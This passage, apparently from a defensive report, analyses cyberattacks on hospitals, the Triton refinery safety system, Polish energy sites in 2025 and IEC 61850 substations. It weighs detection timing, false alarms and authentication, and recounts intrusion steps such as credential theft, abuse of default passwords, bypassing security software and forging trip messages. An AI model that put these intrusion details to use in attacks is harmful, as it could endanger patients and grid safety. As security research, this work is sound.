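The other study, by Pham and colleagues, looked at cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. It found that survival with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 percent at hospitals near an attacked one, according to the 2026 review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent, so the study may include only a few dozen people. A fall is plausible, since minutes matter in a cardiac arrest, but its size is very uncertain.

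These findings can be consistent with the Medicare result. Cardiac arrests and strokes are a small share of all admissions, so a large effect on them could disappear in an average over 74 attacks, many of them mild.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) studied the ransomware that spread through English hospitals in May 2017. It found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, but it found no difference in mortality. However, it counted only deaths in emergency departments, and the Medicare study found its largest effect among patients who were already on the wards.

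### Lost records, laboratories and scans

In nearly all these cases, patients were at risk because staff lost information. None of the accounts describes an intruder changing what a medical device did to a patient.

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, an Israeli hospital. According to *When all computers shut down*, staff did not know which patients were on their wards or who had appointments. The attackers had got past the hospital's protection tools and used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, to lock the machines. The hospital then cut its own internet access to limit the damage, which also blocked access to records, laboratory results and scans.

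The draft by McGlave and colleagues shows the same pattern in billing data. During the first week, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44.1 percent, more than revenue from any other outpatient service. The draft also mentions an attack on a Vermont hospital that disabled the technology used for chemotherapy infusions. Of these examples, this is the closest to a hacked device, but the danger was that patients would miss treatment. Hospitals lost many of the same systems in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed their computers.

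The death most clearly linked to hospital ransomware followed the attack on Synnovis on 3 June 2024. Synnovis runs blood tests for two London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, which postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025, King's said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The trust did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time.

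Because the intruders were in the supplier's systems, even a perfect detector on the hospitals' own networks would probably have detected nothing until the results stopped arriving.

### How intruders reached a refinery's safety system

The Triton case of 2017 came closer to a physical disaster. Intruders broke into Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, and planted malware in its safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. Some of the system's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, protected the burners and the sulfur recovery unit, where a failure could cause an explosion or release hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost at once.

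According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had got through a badly configured firewall into the company's office network by May 2017. They may have entered as early as 2014, the date Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, gave in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). The intruders stole administrators' passwords with Mimikatz, a common tool, came in through the company's remote-access service, and crossed the buffer zone between the office and plant networks. Around 29 May, they logged in to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.

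Each controller has a physical key switch. Someone has to turn it to "program" before the controller will accept new instructions, and back to "run" afterwards. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed the investigators for the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, says the walk from the control room took ten minutes. Staff had left six controllers in the "program" position.

On 2 June, the intruders put an early version of the malware on one controller. Within minutes, the controller detected a fault and triggered an emergency shutdown. The refinery was down for a week.

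Engineers looked for a mechanical cause. Julian Gutmanis, who later led the first response team, said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that nobody did a cybersecurity analysis, and he blamed Schneider for treating the shutdown as a mechanical failure. Schneider told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Removing them cut their power and cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only test whether the parts worked. The parts worked, and Schneider sent them back.

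The intruders kept their access for another two months and ran their programs several times. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down again after their redundant processors failed a check that compares the program each one is running. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to E&E News.

This time, the staff found that someone had sent new instructions to the controllers on a weekend night, when no changes had been approved, and that a remote session was open on the workstation. They still spent a couple of weeks on the problem before Gutmanis's team arrived, and the plant had described it to him as a mechanical fault. Naser Aldossary, a member of the team, noticed a folder named "HP" that contained a programming library. He asked an engineer whether the plant had any HP printers, and it had none. The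 team copied the workstation's disk, but by the time they looked at the machine again, the intruders had deleted their tools. The firewalls had recorded both successful and failed connections, so the team could trace the sessions back to the remote-access service.

### What an earlier alarm could have changed

Idaho National Laboratory lists 46 signs that the Triton attack left, such as unusual logins and traffic to the safety controllers at night. It found that 41 of these came before the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that if staff had followed up on these signs, the plant could have understood the attack in less than ten days, instead of about three months after the shutdown. But the analysts worked from public reports and already knew what had happened. They did not estimate how often the same signs appear at a plant with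 no intruder.

The company's antivirus software had already flagged the Mimikatz traffic. The safety controllers had also raised an alarm because their keys were in the program position, which the malware required. Operators dismissed it because their procedures only asked them to acknowledge it once a day. The alarm was accurate, since the keys were in the wrong position, but it had appeared every day without any consequence.

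If staff had acted on the workstation login of 29 May, they would have had four days to prevent the first shutdown. A correct diagnosis in June would have prevented the second and removed the intruders 63 days earlier. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the August outage cost about $938,000 in lost revenue. That seems low, since E&E News reports that the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day.

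Nobody was hurt, because the controllers correctly shut the plant down when they found a fault. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, who has not stood trial. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. If the malware had worked that way, there might have been no shutdown, and so no investigation, and the intruders could have chosen when to cause an accident.

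### Poland, December 2025: what detection software stopped

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national response team, describes one place where detection software stopped much of the damage and others where it did not.

Detection succeeded at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million people. The attackers controlled an administrator's server and used it to send a wiper, a program that destroys files, to computers across the company. Antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but the company also had endpoint detection software, which monitors what programs do on each computer. This software had placed canary files, decoys that nobody has a reason to change, and it blocked the wiper when the wiper started to overwrite them.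 This stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, and the software blocked that too.

This success is evidence that an alarm can still be useful very late in an attack if the response is automatic and takes effect within seconds. A canary is a simple rule, though, so its success does not show that learned detectors work.

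Between March and July 2025, someone inside the network took screenshots and looked for machines with "scada" in their names, a common term for industrial control systems. The same endpoint software detected a likely attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory, but this did not end the intrusion. In late July, the intruder copied the company's whole password database. The December attackers got in through remote-access accounts that required only a password. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out both intrusions.

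The software also couldn't protect machines it wasn't running on. The attackers used a remote console to boot one server into their own small Linux system and overwrote parts of its disks with random data. Booting it this way presumably bypassed any security software on its normal operating system.

At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the controllers that link each site to the grid operator, in many cases after logging in with the manufacturer's default password. They loaded corrupted software on some controllers and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. At sites with Mikronika controllers, logs recovered later showed network scanning and login attempts on 25 December, four days before the attack. The farms' substations are usually unstaffed, and CERT Polska does not mention any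 detection software there.

Staff at a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people, did not realise at first that it had been attacked. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a hacked wind farm, through the grid operator's private mobile network, to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They scanned the plant's network on Sunday 21 December and connected to three of its controllers on Christmas Day. Between about 5:30 and 7:00 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped the controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

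Maintenance was under way, so the plant blamed a contractor's mistake. Staff started to restore the equipment at about 7:30, but the intruders stayed in the network until 10:10. Their quick work kept the heating on, but resetting the controllers erased the logs, much as removing the processors had erased the evidence at Petro Rabigh. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Its investigation took more than three months.

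### How much time the intruders left

The cases give some idea of how fast a detector and the people behind it would have had to be.

| Case | Early sign | Damage | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petro Rabigh, first shutdown | Login to the engineering workstation, 29 May | 2 June | 4 days |
| Petro Rabigh, second shutdown | First shutdown, 2 June | 4 August | 63 days |
| Large Polish heat plant | First remote logins, March to May | 29 December | At least 7 months |
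| Small Polish heat plant, reconnaissance | Network scan, 21 December | 29 December | 8 days |
| Small Polish heat plant, attack | First activity that day, about 5:30 a.m. | About 7:00 a.m. | 1.5 hours |

Staff would have had days to investigate an alarm raised during reconnaissance, but only 90 minutes if it came on the morning of the attack, before dawn in the week after Christmas.

Incident-response companies publish similar figures for larger numbers of cases, mostly from office networks. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, reported that in 2024 intruders were inside a network for a median of 11 days before the victim found out. The median was 26 days when an outsider told the victim, 10 when the victim's own staff found the intruder, and five when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. The shortest time therefore came from cases where detection had failed. If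 attackers start encrypting files sooner, the median falls without any improvement in detectors.

CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection software, reported that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 to move from the first computer they compromised to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. No analyst can investigate an alarm in 51 seconds, so a hospital that wants to stop an intruder that quickly needs automatic blocking and must accept that it will sometimes isolate a healthy machine.

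### Where a learned detector might have helped

None of these incidents can be counted as a missed detection when calculating a detection rate. In Triton, the known alarms came from antivirus software and the safety controllers themselves. In Poland, antivirus software missed the wiper and a canary caught it. The account of Hillel Yaffe does not specify what kind of protection tools the attackers got past, and the Medicare study has no information about detectors. The cases are also a biased sample, because a hospital that catches an intruder on the first day has no outage to report and so never enters a database of ransomware attacks. Even if every attacked hospital had run a learned detector, researchers would see the failures without knowing how many attacks those detectors had stopped.

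Such a detector would have had the best chance of picking up the scan of the small Polish plant, because a device that suddenly tries every address departs sharply from a plant network's regular traffic. The classifiers that Kus and colleagues tested also detected some scans that were not in their training data. A detector might also have picked up the night-time traffic to the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, but legitimate engineers used the same workstation and protocol, so it might have flagged their maintenance work too.

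Other steps would have been much harder to detect. In Poland, the intruders moved between computers using the same remote desktop tool as the staff, and in the early months they worked mostly during office hours. The intruders at Petro Rabigh worked at night and at weekends, so a detector that had learned normal working hours would have had a better chance of catching them than the intruders in Poland.

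Detection alone would not have been enough in either country. Staff at Petro Rabigh saw several alarms and a plant shutdown but still identified the wrong cause. They might also have misinterpreted an alarm from a learned detector that gave no explanation and had a record of false alarms. Such an alarm would have been most useful in June, when engineers were already trying to explain a shutdown and needed a reason to suspect an intruder.

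### Shutting down without knowing how far the intruder got

Operators may shut down a plant because they don't know how far an intruder has got, even if the intruder never reaches the equipment. Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. By 6:10, staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. The ransomware was in the business network, and the company had no evidence that it had reached the control system. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company stopped the pipeline to contain the attack and keep the malware away from the controls. The pipeline restarted five days later, after drivers had emptied many filling stations in the south-east.

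By contrast, Petro Rabigh's managers restarted the plant in August while the intruders were still in the network, because every day of downtime was expensive. Aldossary told Rhysider about walking outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe.

A detector on the control network could help with this decision. Suppose that, after finding ransomware in the office, an operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intruder has also reached the controls. Suppose also that the detector has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm during the hours in question. If *p* is the operator's first estimate, *d* the chance that the detector would notice an intruder and *f* the chance of a false alarm, then after a period of silence the chance that an intruder is there is

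*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

| Chance of noticing an intruder | Intruder present if there is no alarm | Intruder present if there is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

If one of the best of these detectors raised no alarm, that would be a fairly good reason to keep the pipeline running. An alarm would also be far more likely to be real than on an ordinary day, because the ransom note has already raised the chance of an intruder from almost nothing to one in five. The worst detectors would not change that estimate, whether or not they raised an alarm.

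The operator has to know which row applies, and published detection rates may not help. Kus and colleagues found that these rates can collapse when the training data has no attacks of the kind being detected. An operator who trusted the published rate would then be reassured by a lack of alarms, though it would be almost no evidence that there was no attack.

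## Electrical substations: detection against a deadline of milliseconds

At the small Polish heat plant, eight days passed between the first network scan and the damage. In an electrical substation, a single message can disconnect a power line, and the equipment acts on it within milliseconds. No person can check an alarm that quickly, and most detectors cannot raise one in time.

### How a relay tells a breaker to open

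When a tree falls on a power line, a very large current flows until a circuit breaker, in effect a heavy switch, disconnects the line. A protection relay, a small computer that measures current and voltage, triggers the breaker. The relay's signal travels over copper wires in older substations, but in a digital substation it is a message sent over Ethernet, the type of network that connects office computers.

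Digital substations generally follow the international standard IEC 61850, whose fast messages are called GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event). A relay sends each GOOSE message to all subscribing devices and gets no confirmation, so it repeats the message. The gap between repeats grows from a few milliseconds to a few seconds (Apostolov, 2020, *Time in Substation Protection and Control Systems*). If the first gap is 2 ms and each later gap is twice the previous one, the first four copies leave 2, 6, 14 and 30 ms after the original.

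Each GOOSE message carries two counters. The state number goes up when something changes, such as when a relay signals a breaker to trip, and the sequence number goes up with every repeat. The message also includes the time the receiver should wait for the next one. If none arrives in that time, the receiver treats the message as lost, which may trigger a fail-safe action, as *FDIFormer* (2026) notes. Standard GOOSE has no encryption or authentication, so any device on the network can send a message that looks like a relay's.

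The part of the standard that sets performance requirements, IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2013), sorts messages into six types, from fast protection messages to file transfers. The limit for the fastest class is 3 ms, according to *Design and Validation Practices for Ethernet Networks* (Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, 2014) and *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025), though some researchers use 4 ms. The limit covers the time from when the sending device passes the data to its communication software until the receiving device has unpacked them.

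The message spends little of this time crossing the network. Chelluri and colleagues calculate that a 100-byte message takes at least 0.11 ms to cross 20 network switches, and another 0.23 ms if it has to wait behind a full-size message at every link between them. The rest of the 3 ms is for processing in the two devices. The breaker is much slower. In a test of automatic switches described by Power Systems Design, the message took 3 ms and the switch took 38 ms to open.

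### A blocked trip and a forged trip

If a detector placed inline between the relay and the breaker holds a genuine trip message for 20 ms, the switch in that test opens after 61 ms instead of 41, and the fault current heats and strains the equipment for about 50% longer. If the detector drops the message, the line stays connected until a repeat gets through. If it drops the repeats too, backup relays eventually open other breakers, which usually cuts off more customers than necessary.

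A forged trip message that gets through disconnects a healthy line. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one line, but an attacker who opens several breakers at once can overload the lines that remain. Herath and colleagues warn that such attacks could contribute to cascading failures. A forged message can also give a false breaker position to the devices that rely on it.

Missed attacks and false alarms both matter, but industrial security rules don't allow a security measure to impair an essential function such as clearing a fault. Chelluri and colleagues assume that at most one in 100 million direct control messages may fail, and they count a delay of more than 18 ms as a failure. An inline detector has to meet the same requirements, because every trip message it blocks by mistake is a failed delivery.

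### Where the time goes

The detection delay and the response together have six parts:

- collecting enough traffic to judge, which may be one message, a window of several, or a finished flow
- computing the features
- inference, the time the model takes to turn features into a score
- alarm handling, which includes sending the alarm to a screen and grouping it with others
- a human check
- the response, such as dropping a message, isolating a computer or phoning a plant operator

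Papers usually report only inference time. Hakim and colleagues measured 0.11 to 0.40 ms per record for the four small models that failed on other industrial networks. They timed repeated calls to each model with the features already prepared, so the figures leave out the other five parts.

A detector that works on finished flows may have to wait a very long time for a flow to end. *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors* (Puccetti and Ceccarelli, 2025) gives examples from a widely used office benchmark. One flood attack was recorded as a flow lasting 66 seconds, and a detector that needs the complete record cannot score it until the flow ends. The slowest of the four small models would then add only 0.40 ms. Another flood lasted almost exactly 120 seconds, probably because the recording software cuts off long flows at that point. An attacker can also keep a connection open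 on purpose to postpone detection.

Short flows cause less delay. In the same benchmark, a series of password guesses lasted 0.4 seconds. That delay is acceptable in an office but is more than 100 times the limit for a trip message. Waiting for a flow to end works even less well for GOOSE, which doesn't open and close connections. The relay repeats its messages for as long as it is running, so the flow doesn't end.

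A detector described as "real-time" has not necessarily been timed from attack to alarm. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks Using Stacking Model*, Goumidi and Pierre (2025) sent 100 messages from a small circuit board, standing in for a medical device, to a laptop running their detector, which classified 97 correctly. They timed the training and testing of their models separately, but the live test did not measure the delay between an attack and its alarm.

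### Learned detectors for GOOSE messages

A detector that scores messages as they arrive does not have to wait for a complete flow. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, tested five such detectors on ERENO, a simulated recording modelled on a real transmission line. The recording includes ordinary short circuits as well as seven kinds of attack, and about 93 percent of its messages are harmless.

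The random forest learned from labelled attacks. The other four are autoencoders, networks trained on normal traffic to compress each input and rebuild it. They raise an alarm when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. One processes single messages, and the other three (a GRU, a plain RNN and an LSTM) process the last five or ten. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 when Moore tested the models, without retraining, on a recording from another substation testbed.

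| Model | Messages per decision | Inference time | F1 | Harmless flagged | F1 on the other testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 21.8 ms | 0.952 | 0.4% | 0.141 |
| Simple autoencoder | 1 | 0.04 ms | 0.583 | 7.7% | 0.141 |
| GRU | 5 | 1.1 ms | 0.874 | 0.7% | 0.198 |
| RNN | 10 | 1.2 ms | 0.864 | 0.4% | 0.257 |
| LSTM | 10 | 1.9 ms | 0.869 | 0.9% | 0.257 |

Moore uses a limit of 4 ms and concludes that the four autoencoders are fast enough for inline use. The random forest is too slow, although much of its time is overhead from a software library that isn't built to score one message at a time. Under the 3 ms limit, the LSTM would use almost two thirds of the time, leaving the rest for the normal work of the devices and the network. Moore ran the tests on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor and warns that substation equipment would be slower.

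The window can add a delay that the table doesn't show. A model that looks at ten messages can score a forged message as soon as it arrives, because it already has the previous nine. But Moore counts a window as an attack if any of its messages is one, so the recall doesn't show whether the model reacted to the first forged message or only after several more. With the repeat times assumed earlier, the fifth message of a burst arrives 30 ms after the first, and the tenth after about a second.

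False alarms are a bigger obstacle than speed. The GRU, which Moore recommends, flags about one harmless message in 135, while the requirement is one failure in 100 million. The errors on repeated messages are unlikely to be independent, since each repeat is nearly identical to the message before it. If they were independent, the chance of losing the original and its first three repeats would be about three in a billion, but the third repeat arrives 14 ms after the fault, long after the 3 ms limit. A fault can also make many relays send messages at once, and an autoencoder tends to flag such unusual traffic.

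Moore found that the recurrent models (the last three in the table) kept more of their performance on the other testbed, and took this as evidence that learning sequences transfers better. But all five models were probably flagging everything, like Khatun's model on medical traffic. A detector that does this has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of attacks, so the scores of 0.141, 0.198 and 0.257 would correspond to attack shares of 7.6, 11.0 and 14.7 percent. These shares rise by about 0.8 points for each extra message in the window. A longer window is more likely to contain an attack message, which would explain why the recurrent models scored higher. The two models with the same window length also have the same score, as do the two that judge single messages. Moore expects that resetting the thresholds on local traffic would recover much of the loss, but did not test this.

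*Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses separate models for message order and timing, which helps engineers see why an alarm went off. According to Moore, it had a detection rate above 99 percent and a false alarm rate below 5 percent on real traffic. A 5 percent false alarm rate is much too high for a system that blocks messages. In a substation where 50 devices each send one message a second, even 1 percent would mean 43,200 false alarms a day.

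### Authentication and fixed rules

Herath and colleagues argue that no one has yet shown that machine learning can both detect and stop an attack within the time limit. Moore's inference times partly address that objection, but Moore did not block any messages. Herath and colleagues did block messages, using two methods that involve no machine learning.

The first method is a message authentication code. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short tag from the contents of each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. The second method is a detector with fixed rules that checks whether the counters and timing follow the GOOSE pattern. The team tried both methods on a testbed at Virginia Tech with commercial relays, a simulated power system and a simulated receiving device.

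| Attack | Authentication | Fixed rules | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old genuine message sent again | Accepted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forged message with correct counters | Blocked | Accepted | Blocked |
| Flood of 1,000 messages a second | Blocked | Genuine messages discarded too | Blocked |
| Genuine messages dropped on the way | Not noticed | Noticed but not repaired | Noticed but not repaired |
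| Average processing time | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Longest processing time | 0.64 ms | 0.40 ms | 0.88 ms |

During the flood, the rule-based detector could no longer track the counters and began discarding genuine messages. An attacker could therefore use an inline detector to block a trip command without touching the relay. Authentication prevented this by removing the forged messages before they reached the rules.

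Herath and colleagues estimate that the methods add less than 2 ms in total, including the time to create the tag, and consider this comfortably within the 3 ms limit. The margin is smaller than that suggests, because the 3 ms also has to cover the processing that the devices did before anyone added security. An engineer would need to measure the whole chain on the actual equipment. However, the team used an ordinary computer and unoptimised software, and dedicated hardware should be faster.

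Neither method can restore messages that an attacker drops. That requires a second path, such as a parallel network that carries a copy of every message. Authentication also fails if the attacker controls a relay that holds the key, because the forged messages then have valid tags. Old relays that cannot calculate tags must be replaced or connected to a separate device that calculates the tags for them.

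### Measuring how long an attack runs

For slower systems, the useful question is how far an attack gets before the first alarm. Puccetti and Ceccarelli, of the University of Florence, define attack latency as

Δ*l* = *t*d − *t*i

where *t*i is the time at which the attack starts and *t*d the time of the first item that the detector correctly flags. They pair this with the sequence detection rate, the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one item. The test data must keep the original order, with normal operation followed by an attack, so most flow benchmarks are unsuitable.

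Puccetti and Ceccarelli compared five detectors on three recordings. The first, ROSPaCe, comes from a system that manages public transport and contains 1,173 attacks of six types. The second, Arancino, comes from a small industrial computer and contains injected faults instead of attacks. For the third, they inserted floods into normal traffic from 22 machines that monitor an industrial facility and communicate through MQTT, a common messaging protocol. They set every threshold so that the detector flagged at most 1 percent of harmless items.

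XGBoost and Extra Trees combine many decision trees, LSTMCD is a neural network for sequences, and Isolation Forest learns without labels. The table shows selected results.

| Recording | Detector | F1 | Attacks detected | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSPaCe | XGBoost | 0.952 | 50% | 6.8 s |
| ROSPaCe | LSTMCD | 0.953 | 49% | 5.6 s |
| ROSPaCe | Isolation Forest | 0.644 | 18% | 2.2 s |
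| MQTT | XGBoost | 0.748 | 74% | 6.5 s |
| MQTT | Extra Trees | 0.787 | 72% | 7.8 s |

On the MQTT data, Extra Trees has the better F1, but XGBoost detects slightly more attacks and detects them sooner. The difference is clearest for one type of flood, where XGBoost caught every attack after about one second on average, while Extra Trees caught 81 percent after about nine. XGBoost still looks much worse on these floods by the usual measure, because it flagged only 24 percent of their messages, against 66 percent for Extra Trees. On ROSPaCe, the two best detectors, XGBoost and LSTMCD, have almost the same F1, but XGBoost took ten seconds to detect a network scan that LSTMCD detected in 1.2. By then the scanner could have checked about 300 ports, instead of 37.

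The average latency can mislead because it covers only the attacks that the detector caught. Isolation Forest has the lowest average on ROSPaCe, but it missed 82 percent of the attacks. When Puccetti and Ceccarelli plot latency against the false alarm rate, they use the full length of a missed attack as its latency, which is fairer. The plots also show that the results depend heavily on the 1 percent limit on false alarms. On the MQTT data, XGBoost detected no attacks at any stricter limit, while Extra Trees still caught 72 percent at 0.5 percent.

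Like point adjustment on SWaT, the measure can reward random alarms. Four of the six attack types in ROSPaCe, making up 76 percent of the attacks, always last at least 812 items. A detector that flagged 1 percent of all items at random would catch nearly all of these, while XGBoost caught 50 percent of all attacks. The random detector would detect one type of flood in about a seventh of a second on average, while XGBoost took 13 seconds and LSTMCD six. A limit on separate false alarms per day, like the one Urbina and colleagues used for the water tank, would rule out such a detector and make the comparison more meaningful.

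Attack latency measures only how long the detector waits for enough evidence of an attack. Computation, alarm handling, the human check and the response add further delay.

### Deadlines in plants and hospitals

The table compares the time available in several cases. The ventilator and drug figures are approximate textbook physiology, and no experiment has linked them to a network attack. The insulin and tank figures come from the worked examples for those systems.

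| Case | Time available | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trip message to a breaker | 3 ms, failure after 18 ms | IEC 61850 and Chelluri and colleagues |
| Ventilator stops | About 4 minutes | Brain injury without oxygen |
| Pump stops a short-acting blood pressure drug | A few minutes | Half-life of norepinephrine, about 2 minutes |
| Insulin pump gives too much | 75 minutes to 3 hours 25 minutes | Fall of glucose below 70 mg/dL |
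| Water becomes too acidic | Under 3 to over 5 minutes | Urbina and colleagues, hidden attacks on SWaT |
| Tank overflows | About 10 minutes | Hidden 300 mm error in SWaT's tank |
| Ransomware intruder reaches a second computer | 51 seconds at the fastest, 48 minutes on average | CrowdStrike, 2024 cases |

If a security analyst needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, check it and act, that is fast enough for the insulin case, although the patient is better placed to check. It is also fast enough for an average ransomware intruder if the alarm comes early. It is too slow for the acid tank and the fastest intruders, and it leaves no margin for the water tank. An operator already watching the water tank might need only two minutes, so an early alarm in the control room could still prevent an overflow.

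An analyst would also be too slow for the ventilator and the blood pressure drug. A nurse at the bedside can act in time, but the alarm has to come from the device itself or the patient monitor, because a message to a security team would take too long to reach the ward. Inline blocking could stop a forged command within seconds, but a false alarm could block a genuine command just as quickly. Limits built into the pump are safer because they restrict what any command can do, whoever sent it.

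Automatic blocking is best suited to fast ransomware, because isolating an office computer by mistake is rarely dangerous. Computers that send drug orders or run an industrial process need an exemption, or a response that leaves essential traffic alone.

To block forged trip messages, a learned detector would have to recognize the first one on the substation's own hardware, in a fraction of 3 ms and with almost no false alarms. None of the tests here comes close to showing that a detector can do this. Authentication combined with simple rules can stop most forged messages in time, and a parallel network protects against dropped ones. Relays add further protection if they check their own current and voltage measurements before acting on a message from elsewhere.

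A passive learned detector can still be useful in the same substation. Its alarm would come after the breaker had opened, but operators could learn from it that the line is healthy and that they should look for an intruder before reconnecting the line. The detector also has much more time earlier in an attack. Even one that takes an hour to recognise a scan may leave staff days to respond, as it would have in Poland.

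## False alarms in a security team's queue

Even an alarm raised within milliseconds has to wait for a person to check it. Large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that checks each one, closes those that are harmless and passes on the rest for investigation. If alarms arrive faster than the team can check them, a genuine one waits behind the false ones or a hurried analyst closes it by mistake, and the attack goes unanswered even though the detector caught it.

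*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a 2013 breach at the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool flagged the malware that intruders were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

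### Why most alarms turn out to be harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alarms overwhelming. The 99 percent false alarm rate in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. One survey respondent gave the same rate, with one real threat in every 100 alarms checked, but another reported 50 real threats in 200 alarms, a false alarm rate of 75 percent. These figures are impressions from a small group, recruited through senior managers the researchers knew, and not measured rates.

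Most of the alarms that the interviewees called false were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked as written but the activity was legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. A learned detector has the same problem when it correctly detects that a replacement pump behaves differently from the old one. Improving the model may not help, because the information showing that the change is legitimate is in a maintenance schedule, not in the network traffic.

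Yang, Iyer and Wang counted the alerts at one security centre, which protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The centre logged 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 79,000 a day, and had 11 successful attacks over the same period. That is about ten million alerts per successful attack, although one attack can cause many alerts, and some of the other alerts recorded real attempts that failed. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) still describe the number of false alarms as overwhelming in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

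### Waiting times near full load

Suppose that one analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, and so can check 12 an hour. (A staffing estimate in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) implies the same pace, with 37,000 analysts on each shift for 442,000 false alarms an hour.) Alarms arrive at random, and the analyst takes them in order. If *s* is the checking time and *ρ* is the load, meaning the share of the analyst's time that checking takes up, the average wait before a check begins is

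wait = *ρ·s* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

As the load approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait climbs steeply.

| Alarms an hour | Load | Average wait | Wait plus check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 7.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 27.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 57.5 minutes | 62.5 minutes |
| 11.9 | 99% | About 5 hours | About 5 hours |

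Going from 11 to 11.5 alarms an hour adds one false alarm every two hours and doubles the wait. In the water treatment example, a hidden error could overflow the tank in about ten minutes. An analyst who gets nine alarms an hour is idle a quarter of the time, but would still on average finish the check too late. Above 12 alarms an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 13 an hour, the analyst is 24 alarms, or two hours of work, behind after one day.

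These are long-run averages, and a queue as full as the one in the last row would take weeks to reach a five-hour wait. In other respects, the formula can underestimate the wait because it assumes that every check takes the same time. The wait can double if checking times vary widely. Alarms also come in bursts, for example when a scan touches a hundred devices, which lengthens waits further. Sorting alarms by severity shortens the wait for urgent ones if the detector has labelled them correctly.

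### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker can try to fill the queue with false alarms. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) assumes an attacker who already controls one device on an industrial network, such as a temperature sensor. The device sends valid, harmless messages that a learned detector mistakes for an attack. In Ahsan and Liu's tests, four published neural networks flagged 80 to 100 percent of these messages.

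An analyst could not reliably have used the detector's confidence to pick out these false alarms. One network was more than 90 percent confident in 95 percent of its mistakes, while another was that confident in only 8.5 percent of its own.

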